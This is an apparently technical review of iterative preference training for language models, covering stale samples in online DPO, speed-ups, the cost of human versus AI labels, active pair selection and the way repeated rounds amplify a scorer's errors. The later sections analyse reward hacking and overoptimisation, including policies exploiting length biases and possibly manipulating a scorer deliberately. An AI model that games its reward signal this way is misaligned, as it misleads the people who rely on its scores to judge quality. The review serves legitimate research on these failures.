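Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much old responses hurt performance, separately from any gain in speed. They trained 410-million-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, using 256 updates of 512 samples each. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the *gold reward*, a stand-in for true human preference. It labelled the data for the smaller reward model used in training and judged the final summaries. Before each block of N updates, the policy generated all the responses those updates would use. Training was fully online at N = 1 and consisted of four large rounds at N = 64.

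With PPO, N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results, and at higher N the win rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of N. All the runs still lay on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so old responses only slowed PPO's progress along it. A run with old samples might therefore catch up if it trained for longer, but this would use up some of the time it had saved.

Online DPO was the most robust to old responses. PPO performed better at N = 1, but at N = 64 DPO was the only method that still learnt a reasonable amount. DPO samples two responses per prompt and PPO samples one, so Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested a method that samples two responses and imitates the better one. That method performed worse as N rose, which suggests that DPO's robustness comes from comparing a good response with a bad one rather than from the second sample.

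Larger policies were also more robust to old samples. A 410-million-parameter policy trained with DPO fell well short of its best result at N = 16 and N = 32, whereas a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at N = 64. Enlarging the reward model did not improve robustness. If the trend continues, the 8-billion-parameter policy of Lanchantin and colleagues should tolerate old samples even better, which fits their result at s = 100 in mathematics.

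The usual correction for old samples can itself destabilise policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which make each response more or less likely according to its score. The correction is the same kind of probability ratio that PPO uses, and small per-token differences multiply over a long response. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the sampling copy did, the ratio for the whole response is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

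Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few such responses come to dominate the updates. They track the problem with the *effective sample size*, which by the standard formula is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective size of the batch is 8.5 rather than 100. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce noise. They report stable training on responses up to 128 steps old. The DPO loss has no importance ratio, and its weight on a pair never exceeds 1, so the policy may learn little from an old pair, but that pair cannot overwhelm the rest of the batch.

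Developers of policy-gradient systems keep the interval short unless they correct for off-policy samples. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the samplers received new weights every one to four steps. *LlamaRL* reports a negligible loss from old samples after applying off-policy corrections. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) deliberately reuses earlier samples. Its method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while learning more from each sample. Learning more from each sample would reduce the number of responses needed, which lengthening the interval alone does not do.

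### Measured speed-ups

Noukhovitch and colleagues report that asynchronous online DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser about 25% faster than a synchronous run on four A100 GPUs, with the same win rate. The speedup was about 40% for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, with equal quality in GPT-4's evaluation, and 68% for a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. They also mention a speedup of about 250% at 2.8 billion parameters after further optimisation, but with slightly lower performance.

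In the summarisation test, part of the gain came from faster generation software. The synchronous run generated its responses with the training library, while the asynchronous run used vLLM, which Noukhovitch and colleagues found to be 12 times faster at generation with a 7B model. A synchronous loop that already samples with vLLM, as most of those costed above do, would gain less from becoming asynchronous.

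Later projects report larger speed-ups. *Olmo 3* reports that updating weights during generation increased throughput by up to four times on the same hardware, without reducing accuracy. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports speed-ups of four times or more from a loss function designed for old samples, on tasks that include preference tuning, with online DPO as one of its baselines. Overlapping two stages that used to take turns can at most double the speed, so the rest of a fourfold gain must come from elsewhere, such as less waiting for long responses, faster software or a loss function that learns more quickly.

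Lanchantin and colleagues showed that longer intervals can preserve quality, but they did not time their runs. They expect the benefit of semi-online DPO to grow with s and to depend on how well the software handles parallel sampling. The measured speed-ups come from other systems.

### Six rounds on a single GPU

Using cheaper hardware also reduces the cost. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds of DPO on 8,000 problems and claim to match the performance of reinforcement learning with a pipeline that fits on one 80 GB GPU. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, which other groups trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, averaged 48.8 and 47.7.

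These averages make the models look closer than they are. AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40. A single AIME24 problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between Tu's model and SimpleRL-Zero. On the three larger benchmarks, Tu's model averages 49.0, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4 and PURE-VR 52.8. The claim therefore holds against SimpleRL-Zero, but PURE-VR scored higher on all three.

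DPO took less GPU time than PURE-VR or SimpleRL-Zero, but the savings varied. Its six rounds of 3 to 3.5 hours on four A800 GPUs come to 72 to 84 GPU-hours. PURE-VR used eight A100s for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, and SimpleRL-Zero used 32 of the faster H100s for a day and a half, or 1,152. DPO thus took roughly 40% of the GPU time of PURE-VR, the stronger competitor. These totals come from different codebases, and none of the runs tried to reach a given score with as little computation as possible.

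The result also depends on the starting model. One round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 56.7 to as much as 64.0 on a four-benchmark average, but raised a Llama 3.1 8B model only from 25.4 to 26.5. That Llama model had been instruction-tuned only on a small set of worked solutions, and the instruction-tuned version in the Meta experiment gained far more. Tu and colleagues caution that DPO doesn't explore enough to keep improving a model over long training runs. Their evidence covers problems with checkable answers, where a longer run cannot exploit a reward model's preferences.

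### Distilling the scorer into offline training

DP3O, the offline method proposed in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, removes repeated sampling altogether. It first trains a separate preference model on the fixed dataset. That model then estimates, for each pair, the probability p that the chosen response really is better. Ordinary DPO trains towards a probability of 1 for every pair, whereas DP3O trains towards

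target = α + (1 − α)p

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the original label keeps. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the target is 0.85. If the policy currently gives the pair a probability of 0.62, DPO pushes the two responses apart with a weight of 0.38 and DP3O with a weight of 0.23. Once the policy's probability passes 0.85, DP3O pushes the other way. Doubtful pairs therefore move the policy less.

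The paper describes the results as comparable to iterative DPO with 42% less training time. The timing holds for its controlled test on a 2.8B model, but the quality claim is generous:

| Method | Average win rate | Gain in gold reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

DP3O closed half of the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. It came closest to iterative DPO in comparisons against the SFT model, winning 82.7% to iterative DPO's 84.3%. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, DP3O won 53.2% and iterative DPO won 61.1%.

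Tang and colleagues attributed the advantage of online training mainly to fresh responses. In this experiment, DP3O recovered a good part of that advantage without sampling any, by using a separate preference model. This supports the paper's argument that the preference model matters in its own right, but the remaining gap is large enough that fresh samples could matter a good deal too.

DP3O has a clearer advantage when many of the labels are wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped, it reached an average win rate of 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for offline DPO. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO's win rate fell every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, while DP3O held at 39.9%. At that noise level the preference model is barely better than chance, and each new round trains on its labels as if they were certain.

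There is less evidence from larger models. On Mistral-7B, DP3O reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval, against 15.1% for DPO. The paper describes this as a 2.5-point gain over the strongest baseline, but another distillation method scored 16.6%, so the gain over the strongest baseline was 1.0 point. The paper also reports results comparable to iterative DPO on Mistral-7B in about half the time, but acknowledges that iteration may still do better in some settings.

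### What open recipes do

Published recipes refresh the samples at different stages. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Llama 3.1's developers generated and labelled data in large batches, which corresponds to a high N in the Noukhovitch experiments. The *Olmo 3* developers ran DPO first, then started reinforcement learning from the DPO checkpoint. During reinforcement learning, they updated the samplers' weights after every training step. They said this was to keep the sampling and training policies close together without leaving GPUs idle.

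The standard tools make it easy to refresh the samples often. Most open-source versions of GRPO use s = 1, according to Lanchantin and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common setup in which the Ray library passes data between the training loop and a generation program such as vLLM. Even then, the samples are often slightly older than the theory behind the algorithms assumes, which developers accept because exact on-policy training is slower.

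## What the preference labels cost

Each refresh of the samples produces new responses, which need new labels. Human labels cost far more than the computation. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses a rental price of about $4 an hour for an A100 GPU. At that price, the roughly 10 GPU-hours needed for the example round of 20,000 prompts would cost around $40, while human labels at $1 each would cost $20,000. The GPU-hour figure assumes the faster H100, which costs more to rent, but not enough to change the comparison.

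### Prices for people, judges and reward models

Published prices for one human comparison range from $0.10 to more than $10. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair with fewer than 20 trained annotators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculates $0.67 from Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words per comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a 2026 price of $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

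Length accounts for part of this range. A pair in the worked example has 1,200 tokens including the prompt, or roughly 900 words, which would cost about $2 to label at the Google rate. Using experts or having several annotators label the same pair also raises the cost. The $0.67 excludes annotator training and experts' higher pay. *HRLAIF* (2024) used three annotators per pair and paid ¥6.3, or roughly $0.90.

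Judge models have become much cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put a GPT-4 label at $0.06 in 2023. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) paid $60 for 500 GPT-4 labels, or $0.12 each. The textbook now puts a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than $0.01. The GPT-4o prices in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* are consistent with this, at $0.003 to read 1,200 tokens and $0.001 to write 100 tokens of reasoning.

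A trained reward model is even cheaper. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* estimates a cost of about $0.00013 per example on a rented A100, so scoring both responses in a pair would cost about $0.0003.

| Labeller | Per comparison | 20,000 comparisons | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, small trained team (2025) | $0.10–0.70 | $2,000–14,000 | $8,000–56,000 |
| People, cloud service, short texts (2023) | $0.67 | $13,400 | $53,600 |
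| People, 2026 estimate | $1 to over $10 | $20,000 to over $200,000 | $80,000 to over $800,000 |
| GPT-4 as judge (2023–24) | $0.06–0.12 | $1,200–2,400 | $4,800–9,600 |
| GPT-4o as judge, one order | $0.004 | $80 | $320 |
| Reward model on a rented GPU | $0.0003 | $5 | $21 |

Human and AI labels both cost less for simple tasks, but human labels still cost far more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost $0.083, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Those annotators read one short comment at a time, so preference comparisons should cost more, whether humans or models make them.

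The table assumes one comparison per prompt. With K = 8, finding the best and worst responses by knockout takes ten comparisons per prompt. At $1 each, this would raise the cost of human labelling to $200,000 a round. A reward model would need eight scores per prompt, for about $21 a round. Human labelling is therefore more practical when K is small or when an automatic method chooses which two responses people see.

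The reward model's price also excludes the cost of the labels used to train it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used somewhat fewer than 500,000 pairs fully verified by humans, plus tens of millions of automatically curated pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set gave almost no improvement, so quantity did not make up for the lack of careful labeling. Developers who download an open reward model avoid this expense but inherit any errors it has.

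### Speed and agreement with people

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, a round of 20,000 comparisons takes 7 to 10 weeks, and four rounds take at least half a year. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, so a round requires about 56 to 1,700 hours of judging. A hundred people could finish a round in two or three working days at most, if a developer had already recruited and trained them.

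*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen 3 235B as a judge at about 12,000 samples an hour when it returned only a score, and about 800 an hour when it reasoned first. A round would take under two hours with scores only and about a day with reasoning. The reward model in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* processed 30,600 examples an hour on one GPU, so the round would take about 80 minutes.

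Having the judge reason before scoring made it slower but did not improve the labels. Melikidze and colleagues compared their judge with the existing GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The judge agreed with 76.7% of them without reasoning and 73.5% with it. Without reasoning, the judge spread its probability over several scores, and the average of those scores preserved small differences between responses. After reasoning, it usually put all its probability on a single whole-number score, so it could no longer separate two similar responses.

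The same judge agreed less often with people, matching human preferences 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval's human-labelled data, compared with 67–74% for the preference model of Bai and colleagues. These figures come from different sets of responses, so they do not show that reward models are more accurate than judges.

People also disagree. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT gives about 73% agreement among its trained labellers. A scorer that matches one person's choice 65% of the time may therefore be close to the best possible on such pairs.

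How well AI labels work compared with human labels also depends on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) trained policies on each kind of label and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them. On Reddit summaries, the win rate against the SFT model was 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the gap was wider, at 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% with human ones.

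### Why human labels fit badly into a fast loop

Developers have run loops on human labels, but only for a few rounds. Bai and colleagues ran weekly updates for about five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, in addition to nearly 100,000 from earlier models. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes weekly batches of comparisons, more than 1.4 million in total, and five successive versions of the chat model. Its 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds but does not give a total number of comparisons. At $1 each, the Llama 2 comparisons would have cost $1.4 million.

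Weekly human labeling is too slow for the refresh intervals that worked in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. Their chat runs with s = 10 refreshed the samples 150 times, which would take almost three years with one batch of human labels a week. Training that relies on new human labels therefore has to use a few large rounds, and the responses become stale during each one.

Later labels are also noisier. As a policy improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and its responses to the same prompt become more alike. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a single label identifies the better response 71% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.9, but only 55% if they differ by 0.2. A majority vote would need about 13 independent labels to pick the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 0.9, and about 270 at a gap of 0.2.

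The share of pairs that Llama 2 annotators marked as negligibly different or unsure grew over successive batches, while the share with a clear winner shrank. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response better or significantly better than the other, and discarded pairs with similar responses, whose labels it had already paid for.

Mislabeling a near-tie does little direct harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. But the label costs as much as any other and provides little information about which response to prefer. Developers have tried to reduce this waste by using each human label more than once and by choosing more carefully which pairs to label.

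### A few gold labels and many silver ones

D2PO supplements a small number of expensive preference labels with cheaper ones from a *discriminator*, by default an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Singhal and colleagues call the expensive labels *gold* and the cheaper ones *silver*. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the discriminator labels them, and DPO updates the policy. At regular intervals, D2PO sends some recent pairs to the gold labeller and trains both the discriminator and the policy on the new labels.

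The method starts with 1,600 gold labels. In the four synthetic tasks, it used another 1,000 to 4,000 during training, along with 16,000 to 64,000 silver labels, or 16 to 32 for each new gold label. If a ratio of 16 to 1 held for ordinary chat, 80,000 training pairs would need about 4,700 human labels. At $1 each, these would cost $4,700, compared with $80,000 if people labeled every pair.

The savings varied by task. In one task, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list into a short text. D2PO needed 100 gold labels to reach a reward that took 300 when training used gold labels alone. On arithmetic problems the advantage was unclear. The synthetic tasks used models with only 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

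In the more realistic test, a 7B Llama 2 model learned from 500 GPT-4 labels, and D2PO raised the gold reward more than the alternatives did with the same number of labels. However, its AlpacaEval scores did not consistently improve, which Singhal and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between their gold rewards and the benchmark.

The method needs new gold labels. Singhal and colleagues trained a discriminator on 50,000 labels and then left it unchanged, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance level, at some points in training. The discriminators that received new labels avoided this decline.

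*RLTHF* divides the labelling similarly on a fixed dataset. A judge model labels every pair, people correct a targeted 6–7% of them, and a reward model trained on the result relabels the whole dataset. Policies trained on the relabelled data beat those trained on full human annotation and those trained with the same number of human corrections on randomly chosen pairs. A model judged these comparisons too, so people might not prefer the same policies.

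### Choosing pairs by disagreement

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. Their reward model has a main output and an ensemble of 100 small networks that estimate how uncertain it is.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
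2. For every pair, each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first response.
3. The code sends the labeller the pair on which these predictions vary most.
4. The answer updates the reward model, including the ensemble, and the reward model's scores then update the policy.

Each ensemble member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. Training makes the members agree on responses like those already labelled. On unfamiliar responses, the random networks make the members' outputs differ, so disagreement indicates a lack of labelled data for such responses.

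Variance measures how much the ensemble's members disagree, not how close a pair is to a tie. If every member predicts 0.5, they agree that the pair is a tie and the variance is zero. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would help settle the disagreement. In one example, the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

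With this method, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. At $1 a label, that would save $180,000. The method requires extra sampling, about 32 responses per label, but by the earlier estimates this would take around 37 GPU-hours for 20,000 labels, or roughly $150 at the A100 price.

A reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained by Google on real human feedback, labelled the pairs in place of people. It drew each choice at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels include random noise but not the differences between individual annotators. Because the same model measured the final win rates, the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit it.

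Choosing which pairs to label explains only part of the tenfold saving. Even with randomly chosen pairs, an online version did much better than the offline baseline, which took all its responses from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues updated the policy with a reinforcement-learning method and found that the versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive, so a DPO loop that trains directly on the chosen pairs might save less.

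The 1,000-fold gain in the paper's abstract is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to the measured win rates and projected that one million labels would match offline training on one billion. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

Melikidze and colleagues also used an ensemble to estimate rewards and uncertainty, but their best methods select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote a response, and each selection method picked two for the judge to compare. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible reward gap, given the uncertainty. *DRTS* randomly draws two sets of plausible rewards for the responses, then pairs the response with the highest reward in one set with the response with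 the lowest reward in the other.

The table shows how much an 8B model gained from DPO training on about 60,000 pairs from each method. The first column is an average over four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the judge's average score for the chosen response minus its average score for the rejected one, with both scored from 1 to 5.

| Selection method | Average gain | Quality gap | Responses judged per prompt |
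|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.96 | 2 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 0.016 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Double Thompson Sampling (two likely winners) | 0.023 | 0.27 | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 2.59 | 2 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 2.78 | 2 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 3.32 | 30 |

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Two older active methods, InfoMax and Double Thompson Sampling, did worse than random choice. Double Thompson Sampling found good responses but paired them with others that were almost as good, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

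The benefit for training reward models is doubtful. In the main comparison, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 0.312 and 0.339 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Their average gains over five repeated runs were 0.277 and 0.282. Melikidze and colleagues tuned some settings separately for reward modelling, which may explain part of the difference.

The result may also transfer poorly to an on-policy loop. The 30 models ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so large quality gaps were easy to find. Keeping only the 15 largest reduced performance substantially. A loop that samples from a single policy has an even narrower pool, and that pool narrows further as the policy improves.

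Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling near-ties instead. If the estimated gap between two responses is large, it is already clear which is better, so a label adds little even if the gap's exact size is uncertain. A label is more useful when either response could still be the better one. DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback* benefited from strong contrasts, but the two recommendations can both be right. Zhao and Jun's concerns data for training a reward model to order every pair in a fixed set correctly, while the other concerns data for training the policy.

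### When random choice is as good

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of active selection in online DPO, found almost no benefit over choosing pairs at random. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several scorers, from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family, it gave no consistent gain in win rate, and with some scorers it did worse than random choice.

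Oh and colleagues suggest that a random pair is good enough because responses from the current policy are already informative. This is consistent with the results in D2PO, where choosing the pairs on which the discriminator was least confident generally worked about as well as choosing at random, and did worse on one task.

Active selection did help when training was prone to collapse. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness data, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the scorer, because some runs collapsed. Accuracy barely changed with active selection. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the stronger models.

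The method made each cycle of labelling and updating about 20 times slower. The same slowdown would raise the computing cost of the $40 round to about $800, ten times the cost of labelling all 20,000 pairs with GPT-4o. Active selection makes financial sense when people are paid for each label, but very little when a judge model does the labelling. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so a cheaper or better one could change this conclusion.

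### What a cheap scorer trades away

The textbook describes synthetic preference labels as low in noise and high in bias. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, even when that score is wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 pairs in a round contain a correct but cautious answer and a confident but wrong one. If people choose the correct answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, 1,400 labels favour it and 600 oppose it, so training on them still pushes the policy towards correct answers. A judge that always chose the confident answer in these pairs would get all 2,000 wrong. If it labelled the other 18,000 correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90%, compared with 70% for the people, but it would train the policy to give confident wrong answers. Buying more labels from the same judge would reinforce the error.

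People share biases too, so their errors are not fully independent. But a group of annotators is more varied than a single model, and a developer can use their disagreements to identify doubtful pairs. A reward model's scores don't show which pairs are doubtful unless the developer uses something like the ensemble of Asghari and colleagues. Even then, all the ensemble's members can make the same mistake if they were trained on the same flawed labels.

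An accuracy figure does not show whether errors are scattered or concentrated. Melikidze and colleagues found that an 8B reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, but using its scores as labels in early experiments produced significantly worse policies.

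## Why repeated rounds amplify a scorer's errors

Training in rounds makes a scorer's consistent errors more damaging. It can lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy raises its score by exploiting those errors rather than by giving better responses. The policy doesn't need to intend this, because repeatedly selecting high-scoring responses is enough to cause it.

### Selecting for error along with quality

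Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The best-scoring of eight responses will then score about 2.0 above average. About 1.0 of that is extra quality and 1.0 is error, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. Quality's share of the gain in score is, on average,

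V(quality) ÷ (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance across the responses to a prompt. Now suppose that several rounds of training have made the responses more alike, so that the variance of quality has fallen to 0.25 while the variance of the errors is still 1. Quality's share drops from a half to a fifth. The best of eight is then only 0.3 better than average, and its error is 1.3.

| K | Early round: gain in quality | Early round: gain in error | Later round: gain in quality | Later round: gain in error |
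|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Sampling more responses increases the gains in quality and in error by the same proportion. By the earlier estimate, going from K = 8 to K = 16 takes 84% more computing time, and in the later round it would increase both gains by about a quarter.

A DPO loop also uses the worst-scoring response, which tends to be both low in quality and scored too low. With K = 8, the chosen response is actually worse than the rejected one in about 4% of pairs in the early round and about 17% in the later round.

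These figures come from a model, not measurements. Real errors may be neither normally distributed nor independent of quality. As responses become more alike, the scorer's errors on them may too, in which case quality's share would fall less.

The model also draws a new error for every response, whereas the most harmful errors are consistent, such as extra credit for a confident tone. A policy can learn to use that tone, so each round pushes the policy in the same direction.

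### How a moving reference weakens β

The update can compound such an error even if the scorer never changes. In symbols, the exact solution to the objective behind DPO is

π_new ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β)

Here r is the score, and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the reference model stays fixed, a second round with the same scores and the same β has the same solution as the first, so the policy has no reason to move further. Many loops instead take the last round's policy as the new reference. If r stays the same, the rounds then multiply:

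- Round 1: π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)
- Round 2: π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ × exp(2r/β)
- Round T: π_T ∝ π₀ × exp(Tr/β)

Running T rounds gives the same result as a single round with β divided by T. For example, three rounds at β = 0.1 restrain the policy only as much as one round at β = 0.033.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one padded with needless text. They are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the scorer rates the padded one higher by β. Each round then multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e, or about 2.7.

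| After round | Share of padded answers | KL divergence from the previous policy | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 73%. The third column could mislead a developer who compares each round only with the previous one, because the changes between rounds shrink while the policy keeps moving away from where it started. Real advantages compound in the same way, so early rounds can produce large improvements even with a flawed scorer.

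Actual training departs from this calculation in several ways, which do not all shift the result in the same direction. Developers usually stop an update before it reaches the exact solution, so each round moves the policy less than the formula implies. Pairs that contrast a padded answer with a plain one also become scarce as padding spreads. When 95% of answers are padded, all eight samples are padded for 68% of prompts, so pairs from those prompts contain no plain answer.

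Other departures from the formula make the drift worse. DPO training gives the formula's result only if the labels are drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. At β = 0.1, the padded answer would then win only about 52% of comparisons, but it wins all of them if the loop always labels the higher-scoring response as chosen. The DPO loss on such pairs keeps falling as the margin grows, so with enough training the share of padded answers could approach 100% in the first round, whichever reference the loop uses. The formula also only changes how often the starting model's own answers appear, but a neural network generalises, so one that has learnt to pad may pad more heavily than the starting model ever did.

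The assumption that r is fixed fails whenever developers retrain the reward model between rounds. A later section covers this remedy and the choice of reference.

### Curves that rise and then fall

In 2022, before anyone ran DPO in a loop, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a policy can follow a flawed scorer. They trained policies against reward models while tracking a second, "gold" score that stood in for the truth. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so the gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model also labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

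They then optimised against these smaller models in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

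best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. Both depend on the reward model, and b is unrelated to the β in DPO. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also held when tested at n up to 60,000. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

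Some calculus on the PPO formula gives a rough idea of what it would mean for a loop. The gold reward peaks at one value of d and is back at its starting level at e times that value. Gao and colleagues suggest that d adds up across rounds, since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in their runs. If every round covers the same distance, the scorer stays fixed and the peak falls at round 3, the formula gives:

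| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 70% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 36% | 5% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a fourth round would lose only a little, and a developer could easily mistake the loss for noise. By the eighth round, almost none of the improvement would be left. But the reward model's score would rise steadily throughout, since it grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances. This is an extrapolation from single runs, because Gao and colleagues did not run such a loop.

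Better reward models postponed the decline. Larger ones had a smaller b, and more training comparisons generally led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not postpone the decline. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

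The simple selection model cannot explain the fall in quality. With normally distributed errors, part of any gain in score is always a gain in quality, so quality may rise slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature that correlated with quality in that data can stop correlating with it at extreme values. Their example is length, which is also the best-documented exploit.

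They also warn against generalizing too far from the curves. The gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment could not measure the gap between labels and what people really want. The policies, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and the curves might not hold for policies that can.

### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference pairs, can over-optimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In place of a gold reward, they used the policy's win rate against answers in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

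The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the PPO formula fitted this pattern well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the win rates available at a given KL divergence but did not stop the decline, and Rafailov and colleagues suspect that it may have made the decline worse. DPO therefore learns to exploit other errors besides length.

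A win rate judged by GPT-4 is a less reliable measure of quality than it may appear, because GPT-4 has biases too. A policy that learnt to exploit those biases would look better than it was. This would raise the win rate and hide overoptimisation, so the biases do not undermine the finding that the win rate fell.

### How many labels a long run needs

If the decline comes from a reward model's limited knowledge, more comparisons should let the policy travel further before quality falls. The gain turns out to be small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement available from M comparisons within a given KL divergence:

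largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and KL divergence)

Moving further from the starting policy can still help while the KL divergence is below log M. Beyond that limit, the labels contain no more information to justify moving further, and the policy risks following errors. In this theory, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by only log 10, or 2.3. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 increases both the useful distance d and the largest gain by roughly 11%, and would cost another $180,000 at $1 a label.

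The team tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that selection could reach, using up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and log M explained 99.0%, which was not a significant difference. For the two larger models with noise-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better.

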